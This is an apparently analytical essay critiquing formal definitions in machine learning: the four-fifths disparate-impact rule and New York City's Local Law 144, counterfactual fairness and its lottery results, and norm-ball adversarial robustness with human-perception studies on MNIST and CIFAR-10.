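The ratio is relevant only to step one, and doesn't settle it. As Watkins and colleagues explain, the parties first have to agree on a comparison group. If few of Brooklyn's firefighters are women, for example, a court could compare them with the women of Brooklyn or with those of the whole city. Courts also give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the ratio. These tests measure how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

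Watkins and colleagues correctly conclude that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, but they go too far when they call the ratio irrelevant to such a finding. The Guidelines list it as evidence, and an agency can use it to decide which employers to investigate.

### Three edge cases

Suppose four men and two women apply for four jobs, and the employer hires three of the men and one of the women. The selection rates are 75% and 50%, so the ratio is 0.67 and the employer fails the four-fifths rule. The employer would also fail by hiring two men and both women, which gives a ratio of 0.5, or all four men, which gives zero, so it has no way to pass. Choosing four applicants at random would produce three men and one woman in 8 of the 15 possible draws, so that result is no evidence of bias. The Guidelines have an exception for small numbers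 that covers this case, but the 2014 formula does not.

An employer that selects 98% of one group and 92% of another easily passes the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.94. But it rejects 2% of the first group and 8% of the second, a fourfold difference. Watkins and colleagues note that swapping the good and bad outcomes changes the ratio. At one point they wrongly describe the new ratio as the reciprocal of the old one. In this example, the reciprocal is 1.07 and the new ratio is 4. The table compares this employer with a much more selective one, with 1,000 applicants per group at each employer.

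| Selection rates | Ratio | Extra rejections in the worse-off group |
|---|---|---|
| 98% and 92% | 0.94 (pass) | 60 |
| 2% and 1% | 0.50 (fail) | 10 |

The first gap is far too large to attribute to chance, while the second is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a significance test reverses both verdicts. The problem is worse for decisions where most people get the good outcome. A firm that dismissed 19% of its women and none of its men would pass, because the women's retention rate would be 0.81 of the men's. The Guidelines allow for this case too, since an agency may act on a smaller gap that is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

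They are less help with intersections. Here an employer treats three groups alike and Black women worse.

| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Black | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 51% |
| Both races together | 60% | 51% | |

The ratio is 0.85 by race and 0.85 by sex, so the employer passes the four-fifths rule on both. But the ratio for Black women compared with any other group is 0.70, which is below the 0.8 threshold. In an extreme case, an employer with equal numbers of applicants in each group could hire every white woman, every Black man and nobody else, and it would have a ratio of 1 for both race and sex.

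The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of official questions and answers, states that employers have no obligation to compare subgroups such as Black women and white men. The agencies reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex was unlikely to have one on a subgroup. That may often be true of real tests, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee it. Checking every subgroup also brings back the small-numbers problem, because each one contains fewer people.

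### The case for a crude threshold

The four-fifths rule is practical for an agency with few staff. The calculation needs only the number of applicants and hires in each group. The agency doesn't have to examine the employer's test, or find out how rejected applicants would have done in the job, which comparing error rates would require. The threshold is public, so employers can check themselves in advance and can't easily complain that an official singled them out.

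A gap in selection rates can be statistically significant even when few people would call it important. With 100,000 applicants in each group, rates of 50% and 49.5% differ significantly, but their ratio is 0.99, so the employer passes the four-fifths rule.

The four-fifths threshold is easy to calculate, but under the Guidelines a false alarm could lead to an expensive validation study rather than just a second look. The Office of Legal Counsel counts between 19 and 34 "essential" requirements just for documenting such a study, depending on its type.

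### The threshold in fairness toolkits

Fairness toolkits are software packages that compute measures of bias for a dataset or model. Watkins and colleagues surveyed seven of them in February 2022 and found that six suggested an 80% threshold. IBM's AI Fairness 360, with about 179,000 downloads, called the measure the "disparate impact ratio". One of its tutorials used data on medical spending and gave this as the condition typically wanted for fair predictions, where r is the ratio:

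1 − min(r, 1/r) < 0.2

This treats the two groups alike, so it fixes the problem with majority groups. It doesn't fix the problem with small numbers, and there is no obvious reason to apply a hiring threshold to medical spending.

Aequitas, which has about 84,000 downloads, extended the rule to other measures, including false positive rates, and passed any whose ratio between groups lay between 0.8 and 1.25. Under that test, false positive rates of 40% and 49% pass, while rates of 1% and 1.3% fail despite the smaller absolute gap. The hiring company pymetrics described the threshold in its Audit-AI package as a legal requirement enforced by the EEOC, but it was never a legal requirement.

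Microsoft's Fairlearn had the most downloads of the seven, about 392,000, and was the only one that suggested no threshold. Its documentation warned about using a measure from one setting in another. Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who had looked for a threshold in Fairlearn and, when there was none, taken 80% from AI Fairness 360.

Many of the toolkits also include Feldman and colleagues' method for removing disparate impact. It alters the data so that the groups look alike but keeps each person's rank within their own group. An applicant at the 70th percentile of one group ends up with the same value as an applicant at the 70th percentile of the other. In hiring, this comes very close to the banned practice of race-norming.

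### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and it took effect in July 2023. It covers automated tools that employers use to help decide whom to hire or promote. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

The city's rules define an impact ratio as a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. If a tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median. Using the median creates an edge case, because two groups could have equal shares above it while an employer that interviews only the top 5% of scorers interviews almost nobody from one of them.

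The law handles the intersection problem better than the Guidelines did, because it requires auditors to report ratios for sex, for race and for combinations of the two. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 still complies.

An impact ratio also does not measure whether a tool works. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a reporter who answered an AI interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. An app that made this mistake equally often for every group would have perfect ratios. Local Law 144 does not require ratios by age, although the same article describes a tutoring company that settled an EEOC suit accusing it of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60.

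Few employers published anything at first. By mid-September 2023, Fleischer-Black had found public results from five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance*, student investigators then checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The others may have complied with the law, because an employer that uses no covered tool has nothing to publish. Outsiders usually can't tell which employers use one.

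Official enforcement did little to clarify this. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the responsible city department's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the department had found one. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has agreed to most of the audit's recommendations. These numbers measure whether companies published their ratios and whether anyone checked, so they are not evidence that the law has made hiring fairer or less fair.

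### Federal policy in 2025 and 2026

Executive Order 14281, issued in 2025, was intended to remove disparate impact from federal enforcement as far as possible, and the Justice Department and the EEOC stopped using the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

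On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines were unconstitutional. It argued mainly that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid it. The opinion cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out a promotion exam after white firefighters did better on it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the department had no strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case, so discarding the results was unlawful discrimination.

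This is Goodhart's law applied to a legal rule, and the worry is reasonable for a threshold of any size, since the easiest way to raise a ratio is to change who gets through. But the opinion's remedy goes much further than dropping the number. Employers would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and disparate impact would remain only as a way to detect intentional discrimination.

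Other agencies followed. The Office of Personnel Management announced that it had removed the Guidelines from the rules for federal hiring. In July the Education Department dropped its disparate-impact rule for schools (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The EEOC (2026) proposed to end the annual reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex, arguing that the burden outweighs the benefit.

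DirectEmployers (2026) reports that on June 24, two weeks after the Justice Department called the Guidelines unconstitutional, the White House's regulatory office renewed their record-keeping requirements until June 2029. The EEOC has since sent a proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

None of this repeals the 1991 statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims. New York City's rules for Local Law 144 contain their own formula, so employers there would still have to publish impact ratios even if the EEOC withdrew the Guidelines that the ratios came from.

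## Fairness defined by cause and counterfactual

Selection rates and error rates don't show how a tool reached its predictions. When Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds, they noted that a fair procedure and an unfair one can look identical by such measures, as Baer and colleagues recount. Hiding each person's group from the tool, known as fairness through unawareness, doesn't help much because other features often reveal the group.

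Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned to causes instead. They proposed that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Let A be the person's group, X the other things the tool observes, and Ŷ(a′) the prediction they would have received had their group been a′. For someone with X = x and A = a, the condition is

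P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every group a′. To check it, we need a causal model and three steps:

1. Infer the person's hidden characteristics from what we know about them.
2. Change their group and leave those hidden characteristics alone.
3. Recompute everything that depends on the group, including the prediction.

Their best-known example involves a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group prefer red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a driver's fondness for red equals their aggression, plus 2 if they belong to that group. A member with a fondness of 5 must have an aggression of 3, so their fondness would have been 3 if they had belonged to the other group. An insurer that charges $100 per point of fondness would charge this driver $500 as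 a member and $300 as a non-member. If the insurer first subtracts 2 for members, the price is $300 either way. The insurer therefore has to use race to make its prices fair in this sense.

The simplest way to meet the condition is to use only information that the group does not affect. Kusner and colleagues had no such information in their main test, on 21,790 US law students, because they believed race and sex affected both college grades and entrance exam scores. They instead estimated hidden characteristics, such as a student's knowledge, and used those to predict first-year grades. The typical error was 5 to 6% larger than when they used all the data, including race and sex.

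Kusner and colleagues also acknowledged the definition's main weakness. Many causal models fit the same data but give different answers about what would have happened to a particular person, and even experiments on every variable cannot show which is right. Kusner and colleagues considered a weaker condition that compares only average effects, but that condition would allow a tool to discriminate strongly against half the population if the tool favoured the other half equally strongly.

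### Allowing some effects and blocking others

Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of group on the decision, including effects that many people would accept. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) recounts that in the 1970s, Berkeley admitted 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within departments. It arose overall because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. A rejected woman might have chosen a less selective department and got in if she had been a man, so the admissions were not counterfactually fair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, if sex and admission have no common cause, counterfactual fairness here implies demographic parity. Under that assumption, the overall gap makes Berkeley's admissions counterfactually unfair even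 if every department treats men and women alike.

Path-specific fairness addresses this by blocking only the causal paths that someone has judged unfair. For Berkeley, we could hold the choice of department fixed and ask whether the same woman would have been admitted as a man. Kusner and colleagues included a version of this in the appendix to their 2017 paper, where they considered the department an acceptable influence because the applicant chose it.

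Other researchers took up both ideas quickly, before anyone had closely examined how the definitions would affect actual decisions. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) lists 15 works behind the causal criteria, six of them from 2017 and 2018. One of the six, *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), is a follow-up by the four people who had proposed counterfactual fairness. By 2021 there were versions for medicine, images and text, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022).

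### How the constraint becomes a lottery

Nilforoshan and colleagues examined this using the example of a college that sees only applicants' races and test scores. In the example, race affects educational opportunities, which affect scores. They proved that under counterfactual fairness the college must give every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their score.

For the proof, suppose scores are either high or low, and a change of race could leave any applicant with either score. Suppose also that high scorers in Group A have the best chance of admission, 90%. Had they belonged to Group B, some would have scored high and others low, and their average chance would still have to be 90%. Nobody has a better chance than 90%, so high and low scorers in Group B must both have a 90% chance. Low scorers in Group A would also have had a 90% chance in Group B, so they must have 90% too.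 Everyone therefore has the same chance, which the college must lower to fit the number of places.

A lottery is bad for the college and can be bad for the disadvantaged group. Suppose the college has 200 places and each group has 200 applicants, with 120 high scorers in Group A and 80 in Group B. High scorers graduate 80% of the time and low scorers 40%. Instead of using a lottery, the college could admit 90 high scorers from Group A, all 80 from Group B, and 30 of Group B's low scorers.

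| | Lottery | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted from Group B | 100 | 110 |
| Expected graduates | 120 | 148 |

The alternative is better for both graduation and diversity, so the lottery is Pareto dominated, meaning everyone who cares about either or both would prefer another policy. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, Nilforoshan and colleagues found the same for each causal definition they tested.

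Giving the college more information about the applicants can make the result stranger. If the college also knows their ages, and age has no causal connection to race, the proof applies separately at each age. The college may then treat a 19-year-old differently from an 18-year-old, but it still can't treat a high scorer differently from a low scorer of the same age, so it can select only on age.

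The lottery theorem has two main conditions. The fairness requirement must apply to each combination of observed characteristics. A change of race must also be able to turn any combination into any other with the same values for the characteristics race doesn't affect, such as age.

The theorem on Pareto domination is broader and has different conditions. Decision makers must agree on which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank them within each group, and differ only in how much they value diversity. Each group must include some applicants worth admitting, and applicants' value must vary smoothly, without large numbers tied at the same value. For path-specific fairness, the requirement must also apply separately to a finite number of applicant categories, at least two. Under these conditions, the fair policies are Pareto dominated for almost every possible population. Here "almost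 every" means that exceptions exist, but a population drawn at random from a smooth range of possibilities would have zero chance of being one.

An efficient policy has to set one cutoff per group. With two groups, the number of places and the fairness requirement for one category of applicants already determine both cutoffs, so the requirement for a second category could hold only by coincidence.

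Some variants escape at least part of this:

- If a change of race would shift everyone's score by the same amount, say 40 points, the college can set cutoffs 40 points apart and satisfy the definition. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects unrealistic, but one of the two fair models that Kusner and colleagues fitted to the law school data assumed them.
- Some path-specific definitions compare averages over broader categories of applicants. They escape the lottery, but their policies are typically still Pareto dominated.
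- Counterfactual predictive parity requires that, among rejected applicants, the same share of each group would have graduated if admitted. It can be efficient, although Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that it is dominated in a common case where the disadvantaged group has a lower average graduation rate.

These theorems assign no value to fairness itself. Someone willing to accept fewer graduates and less diversity in exchange for equal treatment across counterfactuals could agree with the results and keep the definition. But presumably few of its supporters wanted a college to ignore test scores and select by age, so the definition fails to serve its purpose in this example.

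Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, offers a different defence. Silva, who wrote the 2017 definition with three others, says that it concerns predictions, and that a college can add other aims when it turns predictions into offers. On this reading, the college need not hold a lottery, but applicants get no guarantee about the decision itself. Silva concedes that the 2017 abstract used "decision" and "prediction" interchangeably.

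By 2017, a reviewer had raised the related worry that a fair prediction may not help someone who still faces discrimination afterwards. Kusner and colleagues responded in their appendix with the example of a bank that lends fairly to women while customers continue to avoid businesses owned by women. They accepted that the bank might find this unfair, but hoped that more loans would eventually lead to more successful businesses and less prejudice. Silva later answered that governments, charities and universities could share the cost of failure, so that it doesn't fall mostly on the borrower or student.

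### Whether a person could have had a different race

The definition assumes that "the same person with a different race" means something. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think it often doesn't, because sex and race aren't parts of a causal model that we can change independently. They argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category, in the way that Sunday Mass is part of Catholicism. In a model where being Catholic causes people to attend Mass, we could send every Catholic to Saturday services at a synagogue instead and assume that being Catholic still meant the same thing and had all its other effects.

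Applying this to Berkeley, they argue that the association of mathematics with men is part of both the social meaning of sex and the problem, so we can't treat the choice of department as a separate and innocent mechanism. They would rather we diagram what makes up a social category, then debate which practices based on it are wrong.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by asking which theory of race the definition needs. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social construct that consists partly of relations of power, we can't easily change it for one person without changing the rest of their life. That leaves race as a biological trait, a view they call scientifically outdated. They also point out that "similar" is vague, so two people could disagree about what should stay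 fixed when they imagine that Nora, a Latina applicant, isn't Latina. They don't reject all such counterfactuals, but they want designers to state first what they take race to be, whom they consulted and what they hold fixed.

Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection in 2017. They treat a change of race as shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make all of them together. Researchers already make one such change in audit studies by swapping the names on job applications. Silva is more dismissive and calls one version of the objection an "old favorite zombie".

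The name swap is well defined, but it changes only what the employer perceives, not the applicant's schooling or grades, so it can detect only direct discrimination. Counterfactual fairness was meant to cover indirect effects too. The objection is much stronger for those, because we need to know what grades the applicant would have earned after growing up as a member of another race.

### Whether it is demographic parity under another name

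In a 2023 conference paper, Rosenblatt and Witter claimed that counterfactual fairness is "basically" the same as demographic parity. A counterfactually fair prediction depends only on hidden characteristics. If these are independent of group, the predictions are too, which is demographic parity. For the converse, they took any tool that satisfies parity and declared its output to be the person's hidden characteristic. The prediction then depends only on that characteristic, so it doesn't change with the person's group.

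Silva accepts the first argument for simple causal models, but not for models in which group and the other data share a cause, or for path-specific versions. He rejects the second argument because calling a number a hidden characteristic doesn't make it a cause of anything. His counterexample is a tool that reports how many standard deviations an applicant's score is above the average of their own group. When scores follow a bell curve, the tool's results have the same distribution in both groups, which satisfies demographic parity. But counterfactual fairness also requires that each applicant would have had the same result in the other group.

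Whether the tool is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation between the score an applicant would get in one group and the score they would get in the other. If the correlation is 1, the tool is counterfactually fair. If it is 0.5, applicants at the 90th percentile in one group, 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, would on average score 0.64 standard deviations above the mean in the other, at about the 74th percentile. Nobody gets both scores, so no one can determine the correlation from data.

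Silva is right that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity differ, and Rosenblatt and Witter's title overstates their result. They cite Nilforoshan and colleagues' proof that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is fixed, and they say that in their own setting they may build any model they like. Their argument does show how little counterfactual fairness constrains a firm that can choose its own causal model.

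They also tested two simple methods for achieving demographic parity on law school data and found them fairer and more accurate than three methods they attributed to Kusner and colleagues. Silva objects that one of the three merely hid race and sex from the tool, which is the approach counterfactual fairness was designed to replace.

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, relate counterfactual fairness to demographic parity more exactly. In their model, hidden ability and group both influence a student's record, and a tool is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies demographic parity among students of equal ability. This is stricter than overall parity, which a tool could satisfy while favouring one group among strong students and the other among weak ones.

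The equivalence also lets them repair an existing tool without retraining it. They rank each student among students of the same group and ability, then average the grades predicted for students at that rank in each group. If a student at the 70th percentile would get 14 in one group and 12 in the other, and the groups are equally large, both students get 13. The guaranteed limit on the unfairness left by estimation falls roughly with the cube root of the amount of data, so halving it takes about eight times as many students. The method assumes the college can work out a student's ability from their record and group, which is much of what people disagree about.

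### Repaired versions in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use counterfactual fairness, but mostly in forms that need less causal knowledge. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) estimate a range of unfairness instead of a single value. Their method lists the causal diagrams that fit the data, discards those that contradict expert knowledge, and computes the range consistent with the rest. It also separates direct effects, indirect effects through factors such as a criminal record, and spurious differences from a common cause such as birthplace. On the COMPAS data, they found that spurious effects were associated with higher scores for Black defendants, and that older age directly lowered scores.

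*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) keeps path-specific fairness but measures how much harm occurs along the forbidden paths and checks how sensitive the result is to the assumptions. The institution still decides which paths to forbid. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the original definition of counterfactual fairness to systems that learn from a series of decisions. It uses this definition rather than demographic parity because a university could satisfy parity by admitting only those women who had faced the fewest barriers.

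Other versions drop the causal diagram. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) notes that complete diagrams are rarely available, so researchers use partial ones or look for substitutes. For credit decisions, *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) compares applicants from different groups whose recorded merits are similar. This is practical, but Kusner and colleagues had distinguished comparisons between two people from their definition. If discrimination lowered one applicant's recorded merits, the comparison uses the lower figure without correcting it.

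*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) scores a model by how much its prediction changes between a real record and a counterfactual one, on data that include health records. The baseline counterfactual flips only the sensitive attribute. A model that never sees the attribute would get a perfect score on that test, and so would the insurer who sets prices by whether people like red cars. The main alternative uses a language model, instead of a causal model, to guess which other features would have changed.

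## Robustness defined as a small distance between inputs

Counterfactual fairness requires a prediction to stay the same when a person's group changes. The most common formal definition of robustness requires something similar of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories such as "cat" and "dog". Its answer must stay the same for every picture close to the original. If f is the classifier, x the original picture and ε the largest distance that counts as close, then f is robust at x if

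f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε

A computer stores a picture as a list of brightness values, here between 0 and 1. Researchers measure the distance between two pictures in several ways. The max norm is the largest change to any one value, the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels that change. If four pixels of a black-and-white picture each change by 0.1, the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 4. The pictures within a chosen distance ε of the original form a "norm ball". *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) recounts that researchers originally kept the ball small so that people would not see the changes.

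### Why the definition spread

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered that changes to an image too small to see could make accurate classifiers give wrong answers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed this to the large number of values in an image in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). In a model that adds up weighted values, changing each of 3,000 values by 0.01 can move the total by 3 if the weights have an average size of 0.1.

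"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" bases its choice of ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel, on the precision of stored images. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which discards differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to changes that small. The paper limits this argument to problems with "well-separated classes". For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it uses an ε of 0.25, about 64 times larger than 1/255. A footnote justifies this larger value by what people can see instead of what a file can store, explaining that each MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits easily.

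The definition made robustness cheap to study. Nobody has to label the altered pictures, because researchers copy the label from the original. Training on altered pictures also worked, and cut one classifier's error rate on such pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a general training goal:

minimise the average, over all training pictures, of the largest loss within distance ε

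The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Training alternates between searching each ball for the picture with the highest loss and adjusting the classifier to reduce that loss. Other researchers built classifiers with certified robustness, meaning there is a proof that no picture in the ball changes the answer.

By July 2018, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) could cite well over fifty papers that used much the same rules. Many of the reported robustness scores were too high, because it is generally impractical to find the exact worst picture within the allowed distance, so researchers test classifiers with the best attacks they know. Researchers using stronger attacks had already shown that 18 proposed defences were less robust than first reported.

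*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy against AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Using the same attacks for every classifier makes scores easier to compare. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field, and finds that robust classifiers are still substantially less accurate on ordinary pictures than classifiers not trained for robustness.

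The leaderboard score, robust accuracy, counts a picture only if the classifier's answer is both correct and stable. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a problem with requiring only stability. A classifier that calls everything a cat never changes its answer, so it is robust at every picture for every ε. With ten equally common categories, its robust accuracy would be only 10%.

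### When distance and meaning come apart

Hardly anyone would notice if a handwritten digit were shifted sideways by one pixel. But wherever the ink has a sharp edge, a pixel changes from ink to blank, so the max-norm distance is close to 1, the largest possible. Gilmer and colleagues give this example, and they also tested Madry and colleagues' MNIST classifier on digits with only the background changed. Every digit remained legible, but the classifier's accuracy was 0%. It still met the definition, because its training covered only changes of up to 0.3. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the general point that norm balls cannot model how pictures realistically vary.

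Two images can also be a small distance apart and differ greatly in meaning. Jacobsen and colleagues altered a photograph of a tennis ball with a nearly invisible change, at an ℓ2 distance of 24.3, and separately replaced the ball with a strawberry, at a distance of 23.2. Any ε large enough to cover the nearly invisible change also covers the strawberry, so a robust classifier would have to call the strawberry a tennis ball. Jacobsen and colleagues admit that the example is ambiguous because the photograph contains a second object. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues give a similar example in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), where replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes the same ℓ2 distance, 19, as adding barely visible noise.

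A classifier has an invariance failure when it keeps its old answer after the picture's correct category has changed. For each picture, there is some smallest change that moves it into another category. If ε, the distance within which the answer must stay the same, is larger than that change, the definition requires an invariance failure. With a smaller ε, a classifier can meet the definition and still change its answer after larger changes that don't affect the category.

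A better distance would solve this in principle, but it would have to place every picture closer to all the pictures in its own category than to any picture in another. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as classifying the pictures perfectly. Anyone who had one could replace the classifier by keeping a single example of each category and giving each new picture the label of the nearest example.

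### What people saw in the altered digits

Jacobsen and colleagues tested this on MNIST in March 2019. They altered 100 digits under the ℓ0 norm and 100 under the max norm with ε = 0.3, moving each towards a similar-looking image of a different digit. They then asked 40 people to read them, mixed in with unaltered digits. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues also tested ε = 0.4 and some digits that one of them had altered by hand. The table gives the share that people read as a different digit.

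| Permitted change | Altered by a program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Max norm, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Max norm, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| ℓ0 norm, about 26 pixels on average | 55% | |

Tramèr and colleagues say that a change counted only if at least 70% of readers agreed on the new digit. But their counts for the ℓ0 digits add up to 107 out of 100, and Jacobsen and colleagues had reported only 48 changes for these digits at that threshold and 14 for the max norm at 0.3. The figures of 55% and 21% are therefore probably based on the most common reading, without the 70% requirement.

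Both papers conclude that training for robustness makes invariance failures more common. The 2019 evidence was mixed. On the ℓ0 digits that people read differently after the change, an ordinary classifier agreed with the new reading 54% of the time, while three of the robust ones did so 38%, 47% and 58% of the time. On the max-norm digits, the ordinary classifier was wrong every time, so the robust ones could not do worse.

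The 2020 results are clearer. At ε = 0.4, people read some of the program's altered digits differently. An ordinary classifier agreed with the new reading for 51% of these digits (roughly 19 of 37), while Binary-ABS, which had a measured robust accuracy of 60% at that ε, agreed for 8% (roughly 3 of 37). The sample is small, but Tramèr and colleagues also trained classifiers at a series of ε values and found that those trained at larger values agreed with people less often.

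The most striking result concerns a certified classifier, which its designers had proved would keep the correct label for at least 87% of MNIST test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time. People had changed their own labels for 37% and 88% of the digits, so a classifier that never changed its answer would also have agreed with them 63% and 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even for digits that people now label differently.

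Ordinary test data could not have revealed the problem. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, so the collection may contain nothing like the altered ones. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each input includes two important numbers. The first is 0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true category. The second is 1 or −1, and in tidy data its sign nearly always matches the first. A classifier that uses only the second number does well on the test data and withstands any change of up to 0.99. But a change of just over 0.5 to the first number can alter the true category while the classifier's output stays the same.

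Rotating and shifting the digits during training made the classifiers agree with people more often, but those trained to resist large changes still did worse than an undefended classifier.

### The ε on the leaderboard

MNIST is an extreme case, since an ε of 0.4 is almost half the range of brightness. The usual leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, uses a max-norm ε of 8/255, or about 0.03. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) found the same flaw on CIFAR-10 at this smaller ε.

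They first raised the best robust accuracy on the leaderboard from 71% to 73.71%. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered test pictures that still fooled their classifier. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this standard, 727 pictures were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set. Some of these showed nothing recognisable, and in 39% of them most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier.

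If people got all the other test pictures right, their average accuracy on the full test would be about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately predicted that classifiers would level off near the same figure, based on how accuracy grows with computing power. The exact percentages are uncertain because the three people were all members of the research team, but a classifier could get a perfect score on this test only by agreeing with labels that no longer fit the pictures.

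They remove the invalid pictures, which raises their classifier's score to 79.49%. This is sensible, but it has to be repeated for each classifier, because the attacks produce different pictures for each one, and a picture's validity may change from one classifier to the next.

An ε of 8/255 also allows visible changes. In trials for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people recognized pictures with changes of that size as altered more than 80% of the time.

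### The toy-problem defence

Gilmer and colleagues anticipated much of this in 2018. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need their altered inputs to be indistinguishable from the originals, and found no compelling example. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop or re-film the picture, and their viewers don't mind. A self-driving car has to cope with a stop sign that has blown over, and no small ε covers that change. They also noted that a larger ε would not help, because a ball big enough to include their altered MNIST backgrounds would also contain other digits.

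One of them was Ian Goodfellow, the lead author of the 2014 paper. By their account, he, Shlens and Szegedy had intended the norm ball as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and had hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems. The best solutions so far had mostly optimised the measure directly and did not seem to carry over.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, replied in February 2019 in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They agreed that norm balls are "highly limited" and do not match real threats. But they argued that robustness in a norm ball is necessary, though not sufficient, because a classifier that fails even this test will almost certainly fail more realistic ones. They added that a precise definition makes it possible to show that a proposed defence doesn't work.

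That defence works for a small ε, because if every picture in the ball keeps its meaning, any change of answer is a mistake. It fails for a large ε. A classifier that always agreed with people would change its answer on many of the altered MNIST digits and so fail the test at ε = 0.4. On CIFAR-10, the people in Bartoldson and colleagues' study would have failed in the same way at 8/255. A toy problem is useful only while the original labels still fit the altered pictures, and researchers had enlarged ε without checking that they did.

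### Language models without an agreed distance

The usual safety requirement for chatbots doesn't depend on an original input. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this removes the reason for measuring distance. Researchers had to keep altered pictures close to the original because, if someone replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog, a classifier that says "dog" is correct. But certain harmful text should never come out of a language model, whatever the prompt, so researchers almost always let the attacker write anything.

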